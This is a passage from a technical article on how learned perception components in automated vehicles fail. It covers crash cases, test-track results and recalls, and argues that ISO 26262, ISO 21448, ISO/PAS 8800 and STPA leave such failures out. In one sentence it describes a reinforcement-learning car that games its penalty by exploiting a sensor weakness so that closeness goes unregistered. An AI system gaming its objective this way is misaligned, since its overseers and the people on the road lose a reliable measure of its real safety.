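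Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, describe such chains as *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern combines a scenario condition $S$ with an error condition $M$. $S$ picks out drives that will end in a crash if the car does some particular wrong thing, and $M$ picks out the sequences of perception errors that make the car do it. A drive $d$ fits the pattern if

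$$S(d)\;\wedge\;\exists\,d'\subseteq d:\;M(d'),$$

which means that the scenario occurs and the errors occur somewhere within it. In one of their scenarios, a car is waiting to turn left across traffic. If the detector misses an oncoming car for several frames, the waiting car may pull out in front of it. The same misses would usually have no effect on a car going straight ahead.

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle in its lane. The car is travelling at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), and its lidar detector runs at ten frames a second. Normally it brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stops 4 m short. Its hardest braking is only 2.86 m/s², so it has little reserve if it stops braking for a moment. They combined calculation with simulation to find the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable. This interruption lasts 0.48 seconds and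 begins 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle, assuming the car accelerates as hard as it can because the lane appears clear.

A short calculation reproduces the result. At that point, gentle braking has slowed the car to 7.9 m/s. Accelerating at 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds brings it to 9.4 m/s and leaves 15.5 m to the stopped vehicle. The car then needs 15.4 m to stop at 2.86 m/s², so a longer interruption ends in a crash.

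An interruption of 0.48 seconds lasts five frames, but the tracker loses the vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row. The detector therefore has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times before the car can hit it.

To estimate how often that happens, Salay and colleagues measured misses in single frames. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames, which they raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of at least 14 is

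$$\sum_{k=14}^{55}\binom{55}{k}\,0.067^{k}\,0.933^{\,55-k}\approx 1.15\times10^{-5},$$

or about 1 in 87,000 approaches. For crowded scenes they had only 67 frames. The measured miss rate was slightly lower there, at 4.5%, but the allowance for such a small sample raised it to 11%. As a result, crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the combined estimate although they make up only about 4% of the data.

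A learned shortcut undermines the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. If a detector misses a vehicle because of its unusual shape or its surroundings, the cause is still present in the next frame. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in later frames too. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same 6.7% of vehicles in every frame and no others. The miss rate per frame is the same as before, but the probability of at least 14 misses is now 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times as high as with independent misses. Engineers therefore can't infer the collision risk from the miss rate per frame unless they also know whether the detector keeps missing the same objects.

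### What a delay costs at 50 km/h

For a person in the road, what matters is the delay between the moment she becomes visible and the moment the car starts to brake. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m in each second of delay. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs another 12 m to stop:

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\approx 13.9\,t+12.1\ \text{metres}.$$

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead and stays in the car's path:

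| Delay before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Car stops 14 m short |
| 2.0 s | Car stops 0.2 m short |
| 2.2 s | Impact at 23 km/h |
| 2.5 s | Impact at 37 km/h |
| 2.9 s | Impact at 50 km/h |

After two seconds of missed frames, the car has no safety margin left but can still stop without hitting the pedestrian. After another 0.9 seconds, or nine frames, it hits the pedestrian at full speed. If the pedestrian had stepped out 60 m ahead, the car would have stopped in time even after 2.9 seconds, so whether a run of missed frames is hazardous depends on the distance to the pedestrian.

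A detector adds this kind of delay when it misses a person half-hidden behind a parked car and reports her only once she has fully emerged. A test that counts a person as detected if any frame has a correct box around her would still record a success.

### Reflective clothing on a test track

Track tests cover every step from the image to the speed at impact. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 car models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path in the dark. The dummy wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white. Light towers provided an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing; the US government recommends 20 lux.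 The cars used low beams in every test.

The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed, where 100% means that the car stopped in time:

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
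| Honda CR-V, 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, 0 lux | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, 0 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

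In extra runs with high beams, no road lighting and the dummy in black, the CR-V reduced its speed by 40% and the CX-5 by 68%.

The most informative comparison is between plain black clothing and the same clothing with strips, because only the strips changed. At 20 lux, the CX-5's speed reduction fell from 84% without strips to zero with them, and the CR-V's fell from 39% to zero. This is strong evidence that the strips caused these failures. Kidd notes that such strips help human drivers, who quickly recognise a person from the way the strips move.

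Why the strips had this effect is much less clear. A network trained on few images of people in reflective strips, or one that relied on the usual appearance of a clothed body, could fail to recognise a pattern of bright bars as a person. But strong reflections could also overexpose parts of the camera image, or a hand-written filter could discard them. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle.

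The Forester's success shows that a production car can handle these conditions, but not which of its differences from the other two cars matters. The cars may differ in their sensors as well as their training data. The eight SUVs in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, an earlier series of night tests, variously used one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, or radar alone.

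Some results were also worse in brighter light. The CR-V reduced its speed by 95% for the dummy in white at 10 lux but by 62% at 20 lux. A shortage of light cannot explain that, but a learned dependence on contrast, the camera's exposure control or variation between runs could. To test the training-data explanation, the manufacturers would have to retrain their networks with more images of people wearing strips, leave the hardware and other software unchanged, and repeat the runs.

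The study shows that a car's rating with a dummy in one outfit may reveal little about its performance with other outfits. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the IIHS's standard night test, in which every dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers.

The direction a person walks can also matter. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu analysed NHTSA-supervised tests of eleven cars from model year 2020. Each car approached a dummy that was either crossing the road or facing away from the car, standing or walking ahead of it. In daylight, one car gave no warning in six crossing runs but warned in all six runs with the dummy facing away. Another warned in all eleven crossing runs but in only one of the five runs with the dummy facing away.

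The two cars failed in opposite cases, so at least one system could handle each view of the dummy. Gaps in the training data could explain the differences, as could the rules for issuing a warning, since a system may detect a person and still not predict a collision. The manufacturers' training data are not public, so Hsu instead reviewed the published descriptions of eight pedestrian datasets. Hsu found no mention of snow, fog or smoke, and no record of whether the headlights were on low or high beam.

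### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, obtained the system's own record of the last seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the system classified her and where it predicted she would go:

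| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
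| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough. The car was still 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. But the software never predicted that she would continue across the road. Whenever its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so she usually appeared to be a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted longer, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

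The rules for emergencies added to the delay. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system also had to increase braking gradually, up to a limit of 7 m/s². Under those limits, a stop from 72 km/h takes about 42 m, so the car would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software still classified her as a bicycle in the next lane. The system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

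Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result could have been worse.

According to the NTSB, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not provide for jaywalking pedestrians. The crash closely resembles the example of a braking system that relies on crossing stripes, but here the assumption was part of the design, and the NTSB did not show that a network had learned it from recordings. Having too few training examples of people pushing bicycles at night could have contributed to the changing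 classifications, but the NTSB did not report any test of the training data.

The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. In the terms of ISO 21448, the system's failure to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks was a functional insufficiency, and the woman crossing the road was the triggering condition. Uber's cars had already driven the same route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

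### Recalls and investigations of driverless cars

In the United States, companies report safety recalls to NHTSA, even when the only fix is a software update. Several recent filings concern driverless taxis.

**School buses.** US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm extended. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, in October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. It said its cars had stopped or slowed for a bus and then driven on too early (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

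Waymo traced this to an interaction between two parts of its software. An existing feature made a car move on if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. An August 2025 release changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users, and it began to wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus. The cars had responded to the buses at first, so a simple failure to detect them does not explain the behaviour. The new prediction method may have been trained on recorded traffic, but Waymo did not disclose how it worked. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

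Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess the remedy and find what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after the remedy was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

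Such a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also notes that NHTSA keeps the total count confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March. If the later incidents have the cause Waymo described, the remedy was inadequate; otherwise, Waymo's account explains only some of the incidents.

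**Construction zones.** In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted motorway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

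The Phoenix incidents are the better evidence of a perception problem, because Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Temporary signs and cones appear in many arrangements, and a shortage of recorded examples could make them hard to recognise. The phrase "and/or" leaves open whether the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the zone or recognised it and entered anyway. Waymo's update changed both recognition and priorities, so even if it worked, it would not show which had been at fault.

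**Flooded roads.** A recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles in May 2026 shows why engineers need to distinguish failing to recognize a hazard from failing to respond to it. On a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), an empty car detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). More training images of flooded roads would not necessarily have helped, since the system had already detected the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from such roads when the risk of flooding was high.

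**Smoke.** On 20 June 2026, an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles and acknowledged, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The public datasets that Hsu reviewed lacked smoke, and Zoox's training data may have too, but those datasets date from 2010 to 2020 and Zoox may not have used them. Smoke can also hide a scene from the sensors, regardless of how the network was trained. A week before the recall, the top US auto-safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

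**A person beside the car.** An earlier Zoox recall concerned vehicles losing track of a person. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox describes rare cases in which a stopped or very slow vehicle may start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. Training data may be one cause, since it probably includes few people lying down, but a person that close may also be in a blind spot or partly outside a sensor's view.

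In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation and recorded that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Late detection could have contributed. But if the child became visible within the car's stopping distance at the speed it was traveling, even perfect detection could not have prevented the impact, and the car would have needed to slow beforehand.

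### Why public filings rarely settle the cause

In the table below, "established" means published evidence supports the explanation and leaves no serious alternative. "Plausible" means the evidence fits the explanation but also fits others, and "undisclosed" means too little information is public to judge. The immediate cause is what went wrong in the car, and the role of training data is a separate question about why.

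| Case | Immediate cause | Training data as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective strips, CR-V and CX-5 | Established: the strips suppressed braking | Plausible |
| Missing warnings in the NHTSA tests | Undisclosed | Plausible |
| Tempe crash | Established: design limits and an inattentive operator | Undisclosed |
| Waymo, school buses | Plausible: wrong prediction triggered a priority rule | Undisclosed |
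| Waymo, construction zones | Plausible: failed recognition, wrong priorities or both | Plausible |
| Waymo, flooded road | Established: car detected the water but did not stop | Undisclosed |
| Zoox, smoke | Plausible: software did not detect the smoke | Plausible |
| Zoox, person beside the car | Established: software stopped detecting the person | Plausible |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

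None of these cases has been traced to training data. This is only weak evidence that training data was not involved, because hardly anyone outside the companies could have found out. Waymo left the cause field on NHTSA's recall form blank for its school-bus, construction-zone and flooding recalls, and Zoox left it blank for its smoke recall. But Zoox said it had investigated the root cause, so it may know more than it published.

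A completed field can be just as uninformative. Avride, another self-driving company, recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 because they could move into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for other cars. The company attributes this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) to "scenario-dependent constraints" that may lead to inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". This wording could describe a learned shortcut, a gap in the data or a badly chosen rule, so the immediate cause and the role of training data remain undisclosed.

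Companies can also reduce a risk without identifying its cause in the data. Waymo could keep cars off roads that might flood without finding out why its system had kept driving. Its school-bus update combined the correction with other improvements to how its cars behave around buses, so even if the incidents had stopped, Waymo could not have concluded from that alone which change was responsible.

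Even a full crash investigation may not examine the training data. The NTSB had Uber's sensor recordings, classifications and planned actions, which were enough to reconstruct what the system did. Investigators would also have needed the network and its training data to find out whether the network misclassified the woman because of how it was trained. They could then have replayed the approach with the bicycle removed or a crossing added, and retrained the network on a different mix of examples, to see whether its classifications changed.

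## Why conventional hazard analysis leaves these failures out

Before a car goes on sale, its developers have the network, its training data and time to study both, which outside crash investigators usually lack. Developers who follow ISO 26262 use that time to list hazards and look for their causes. For the braking system that relies on crossing stripes, the established methods identify the right hazard but give analysts no way to find its cause.

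### The risk assessment already lists the hazard

With illustrative ratings for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C), four rows of a HARA for this system might be:

| Malfunction | Situation | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian | Person on a marked crossing, car at 50 km/h | S3 | E3 | C2 | ASIL B |
| No braking for a pedestrian | Person steps out from behind a parked car, no crossing, car at 50 km/h | S3 | E2 | C3 | ASIL B |
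| No braking for a pedestrian | Person in a car park, car at walking pace | S1 | E3 | C1 | QM |
| Braking for no reason | Motorway, another car close behind | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |

The row with the parked car describes the event that the shortcut makes likely. Its safety goal, "the system shall brake for a pedestrian in the vehicle's path", also covers people away from crossings. HARA works here because analysts rate what the car does, and the pedestrian's injuries are the same whether a cable came loose or a network learned the wrong rule.

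The table rates exposure by how often each situation arises, as if the malfunction could occur in any of them. That is reasonable for a loose cable, which is no more likely to fail on a street without crossings. But the shortcut causes misses only where there is no crossing, which is also where the driver has the least warning.

### A component FMEA finds no broken component

To look for causes, analysts can go through the system part by part in an FMEA. Every failure below has the same possible effect, that the car does not brake for a pedestrian:

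| Component | Failure mode | Cause | How the car could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | Blurred image | Crack or dirt | Image-quality check |
| Camera cable | No image | Loose connector | Missing signal |
| Processor | Corrupted calculation | Memory error | Memory check |
| Detector network | No box around a pedestrian | "Wrong output" | None |

The FMEA row for the network gives the right failure mode and effect, but the cause it lists, "wrong output", only restates the failure mode. No part has broken, and the program has run as written. An analyst might want to enter "unsuitable training data" as the cause, but the training recordings are not a component of the car, so they have no row unless the team extends the FMEA to the training process.

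The empty last cell is just as serious. The other checks compare a component with its normal condition, but a detector that relies on stripes is working normally when it fails to detect a person.

### A fault tree needs a probability

In a fault tree for "car does not brake for a pedestrian", any one of these branches is enough:

- The brakes do not respond.
- The brake controller sends no command, because of a power failure or a programming error.
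- The detector does not report the pedestrian, because
  - no image arrives (severed cable, failed camera),
  - the image is unusable (cracked lens),
  - the processor corrupts the calculation (memory error), or
  - the network gives a wrong output for a good image.

Analysts can break most of these events down further and give each a probability, but they have no established way to break down a wrong output for a good image. They would normally leave that event undivided and assign it a probability.

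No single failure rate is right for a detector whose misses depend on where pedestrians are. In the worked example with half-hidden pedestrians, the detector misses nobody on a crossing and 20% of the people elsewhere. If a share $q$ of pedestrians are away from crossings, the miss rate is $0.2q$. That gives 2% on the streets where the fleet recorded its data, 20% on a road with no crossings, and zero on a shuttle route where people can reach the lane only at crossings. Heat and vibration also change how often a connector fails, but engineers can measure those effects in a laboratory without knowing where pedestrians will walk.

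For a rough comparison within this branch, suppose that once in 10,000 hours of driving, a car meets a person away from a crossing who will be hit unless the system brakes. Suppose also that the hardware just meets the ASIL B limit of 100 failures per billion hours, and that each failure goes unnoticed for ten hours. The hardware is then out of action for a millionth of the time, so it causes one missed emergency in 10 billion hours. The shortcut causes one in 50,000 hours, or 200,000 times as many. The ASIL B limit does not apply to the shortcut's misses, because no hardware failed.

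Fault trees can also overstate the benefit of redundancy. Suppose two camera detectors each miss 20% of the people away from crossings. A fault tree that treats the detectors as independent gives a 4% probability that both miss the same person. But if both learned from the same recordings to discount half-hidden figures when there are no crossing stripes, they miss the same people, and the probability is still 20%.

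### New hazards or only new causes

Safety engineers disagree about how much of their practice needs to change because of these gaps. Some think only the causes of failure are new, so existing methods need extending. Others think that dividing a system into parts and checking each part against a specification does not suit a function defined by training examples.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* gave arguments for both views in 2017. It found no new types of failure in learned components. A flaw in the training set, learning algorithm or network layout can only make incorrect outputs more frequent, and most ordinary software failures are also incorrect outputs. The paper concludes that the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis still apply, although engineers need new tools to find the flaws. A car trained by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close to others, might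 exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they don't register when it is too close. The paper attributes even this strange failure to a fault in the reward, which ISO 26262 can accommodate.

The paper finds a deeper problem in specification. ISO 26262 follows the *V model* of development, in which engineers refine safety goals into increasingly detailed requirements down one arm of the V, then test each level against its requirements up the other. This assumes that the requirements completely describe the component's behaviour. A training set cannot do this, because a network that fits it well is correct only with respect to those examples. The paper adds that "pedestrian" may be impossible to specify fully, because people, too, recognise such categories partly from examples.

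Partial rules are possible, such as the paper's suggested rule that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall. Such a rule can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a person the detector never drew a box around.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of ISO 26262 is lost without a specification, or without software that people can read and understand. For each ASIL $a$, they computed

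$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)},$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ remains usable and 0 otherwise, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Averaged over the four ASILs, the usable shares were:

| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable software | 50% | 52% |
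| A specification, but unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector usually has neither a full specification nor an interpretable network. Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for the two conditions combined, but together they cannot leave more methods usable than either does alone, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods remain usable. These percentages weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, not by how many dangerous errors each would find.

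They argue that someone who could read a pedestrian classifier's logic would notice bad reasoning even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. A reviewer who saw the rule "white stripes below make a pedestrian more likely" would question it at once, but a neural network spreads that rule over millions of numbers, where a reviewer would not see it.

The 2025 National Academies report keeps the V model's phases but replaces much of what engineers do in them. Since training examples can never be a complete specification, engineers would specify how much data they need and along which dimensions it must vary, set a required accuracy for each scenario, and test for spurious correlations. According to the report, current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards".

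According to the report, safety depends on a form of smoothness, in which an input between training examples gets an answer between theirs. A network can have this property and still miss the half-hidden pedestrian. Among the training examples with weak views away from crossings, 40 were pedestrians and 288 were other things, so a network that interpolates well between them still answers "not a pedestrian".

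Much of the disagreement is about what the specification covers. For the car as a whole, "brake for a pedestrian in the path" is a clear requirement, and the car violates it when the detector misses the pedestrian. A team could also write a requirement for the training data, such as "a quarter of recorded pedestrians must be away from crossings", and check the data against it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* makes the general point that engineers can specify data requirements carefully and verify the recordings. A dataset with too few pedestrians away from crossings would then contain a fault in the ordinary sense, but the same dataset would pass every check if nobody had written that requirement.

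The worked HARA supports the view that these failures add new causes but no new vehicle-level hazards. The FMEA and the fault tree support critics of that view, because engineers can extend those methods to the data only after deciding what the data should have contained. Such a requirement must also set a high enough proportion. In the earlier example, the best rule changed only when the proportion exceeded 72%, so a detector trained on data that met the 25% requirement could still miss half-hidden people away from crossings.

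### What ISO 21448 adds and where it stops

Under ISO 21448, analysts can fill in the cause that the FMEA left blank. They can list the reliance on stripes as a functional insufficiency and a half-hidden person away from a crossing as its triggering condition. The team can then record scenes that meet this condition, measure the miss rate in them, and change the system if the rate is too high. ISO (2021), a draft of the standard, has a whole clause on identifying such insufficiencies and conditions.

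An analyst has to think of crossings before the absence of one can be listed as a triggering condition. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the automotive standards body ASAM, describes the process as resting mainly on identifying such conditions. Low sun and heavy rain are obvious candidates because they degrade the image. A street without a crossing on a clear afternoon is an ordinary scene in which the camera works well, so an analyst has no obvious reason to list it.

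A shortcut is also hard to place in the scheme that Patel and colleagues describe, in which developers sort scenarios into known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous. Every developer knows that people cross the road away from crossings, but nobody knows that this scenario is hazardous for this particular network. A team could reasonably classify it as "known, not hazardous" and look for hazards elsewhere.

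The trigger may also be a combination of ordinary features, such as a half-hidden person where there is no crossing, so listing every feature of a street separately would still miss it. If analysts described each scene by 30 yes-or-no features, there would be 1,740 combinations of two feature values and 32,480 combinations of three.

According to ASAM, developers following ISO 21448 need more than hazard lists. They also need evidence that the car is sufficiently unlikely to meet unsafe scenarios that nobody has identified, and driving tests can supply some of it. Test cars often meet ordinary triggers, which helps, but these triggers are hard to recognise because the 40 misses in the usual test set look like scattered errors until someone sorts them by whether there was a crossing.

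The standard also gives less guidance below the level of the whole vehicle. Salay and Czarnecki found that an early draft dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed requirements for software development. The published edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does cover insufficiencies in the specification and performance of individual electronic elements.

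### Components with a QM rating

When a component gets the low rating of QM in the HARA, teams often exclude it from closer safety analysis, so they may never look for the causes of its failures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argues against this exclusion with a worked case.

A feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways uses a neural network to check that the car is on one. The network can mistake a similar road alongside for the motorway, in which case the system offers the feature and the driver accepts. In the HARA, the engineers rated this unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These ratings add up to 6, which gives QM. The engineers noted that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where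 it is safe. In a parallel analysis under ISO 21448, they gave the same severity and controllability ratings. Because both were above zero, that standard required a further assessment of the remaining risk.

The two results differ because low exposure can lower a HARA rating to QM, whereas this first step under ISO 21448 does not consider exposure. The car-park row in the HARA above would likewise be rated QM under ISO 26262 but be a candidate for further analysis under ISO 21448. This matters for shortcuts because analysts may rate a situation's exposure as low for the same reason that the training data contains few examples of it.

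The case shows that the second analysis identifies failures that the first leaves out. It does not show how dangerous the feature is, because the engineers assumed that the remaining risk was too high. The threshold is also very low, since almost any function that helps to steer or brake a car has some situation in which severity and controllability are both above zero. Teams therefore still need a way to decide which networks to examine most closely.

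### ISO/PAS 8800

If that assessment leads back to a learned component, the Qualcomm engineers recommend following ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification rather than a full International Standard. It covers three sources of dangerous behaviour in AI elements: random hardware errors, systematic errors and *output insufficiencies*. The detector's missing box is an output insufficiency, because the network ran correctly but its answer was still not good enough.

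ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In this respect, it is consistent with the view that machine learning introduces new causes of hazards but no new hazards. Engineers take a hazard such as "no braking for a pedestrian" from the vehicle-level analysis and use ISO/PAS 8800 to work out how the network could contribute to it. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, and it adds a causal model of how those insufficiencies arise.

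Clause 11 sets out a safety life cycle for datasets, in which each dataset has its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. The Qualcomm paper emphasizes that developers must be able to trace each safety requirement for the AI system to requirements for the data, and back again. For the braking system, "detect pedestrians regardless of road markings" would lead to a requirement for recordings of pedestrians away from crossings. A reviewer would be able to see if a link between these requirements were missing, which a component FMEA would not show.

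Clause 13 covers the safety analysis of the AI system. As the Qualcomm paper summarises it, analysts look for errors that could violate the safety requirements, investigate their causes and propose measures, which may include changes to the dataset. The clause also covers analysis that starts from test results. A team could therefore start with the 40 missed pedestrians and look for what they have in common, even if it had not considered crossings beforehand.

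For this work, the paper recommends mostly established methods, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA. ISO/PAS 8800 allows analysts to apply these methods to data and training, and includes a place for this in the process. It sets no figure for an acceptable miss rate or the make-up of a dataset. ISO explains that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project must make its own argument that the system is safe enough.

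Developers have the 2024 document for now, but it is already due for replacement, and ISO lists it as "to be revised". A proposal to add a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was dropped in March 2026, and on 7 October ISO registered the first two parts of a full International Standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and leave room for later parts on specific methods such as machine learning. DIN, the German standards institute, also lists two supporting reports begun in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

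### STPA for learned components

Among the established methods, STPA comes closest to handling a shortcut, because analysts look for unsafe commands, called *unsafe control actions*, which can occur even when no part is broken. But *RL-STPA* (2026) points out that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components and need reinterpreting for learned control policies.

For the braking system, one unsafe control action is "no brake command while a person is in the path". In one scenario that leads to it, the detector's output shows an empty lane. This scenario is more useful than "component failed", but analysts then face the same obstacle as in the FMEA. The control diagram shows the detector as a single box, and the detector's output is wrong because of events before the car was built.

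In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found this limitation throughout. Only two papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none analysed the inside of the learned component. Their extension, DeepSTPA, covers both the development process and the component's internal layers. In a case study of emergency braking trained by trial and error, they identified unsafe actions by developers, such as designing an incomplete reward, and flaws in individual layers, such as a filter window too large to pick up detail. Analysing layers seems less suited to finding shortcuts, since a well-designed layer can detect a spurious cue, such as stripes, as easily as a relevant one, such as legs.

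In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to five stages, from gathering information to deployment, and applied it to a motorway driving system. Of the 14 unsafe control actions they present, 11 arise before deployment. One is omitting tunnel entrances, which have sharp contrasts of light, from the training scenes. Another is training that leaves the network poor at detecting small obstacles on the road, which they attribute to too few examples, poor labels or the network's design.

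Both teams rate their own method as the more comprehensive but concede that it takes more time and effort than simpler methods. Neither reports a trial in which independent analysts used its method to find a known flaw. The data-related causes that Kou and colleagues list are mainly gaps and labelling errors, and none is a correlation, such as pedestrians nearly always appearing on striped crossings.

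A hazard analysis based on controllers and feedback can still cover a failure caused by a spurious correlation in training data. The analyst can treat the team that chooses the recordings as a controller. The team's unsafe action is to supply recordings in which nearly all pedestrians are on crossings, and its feedback is the detector's test result. If that result is a single average miss rate of 2%, the team has no reason to change anything. An analyst could notice this missing feedback without having thought of crossings and could require test results for each type of scene, but somebody would still have to decide which types to count.

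## Building hazard lists from the scene and the sensors

Developers can choose which scenes to test by going step by step through everything that might go wrong between a street and a camera system's output. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) does this for computer vision with HAZOP, the guide-word method from the chemical industry, and provides a checklist of 947 entries. Members of the same group later extended the analysis to lidar, and other researchers have applied guide words to the car's world model and to the road environment. These lists cover many conditions that spoil an image or surprise a driver. It is harder to use them to anticipate that a detector will fail on a clear image of an ordinary street because the street has no crossing.

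### From a ray of light to 947 entries

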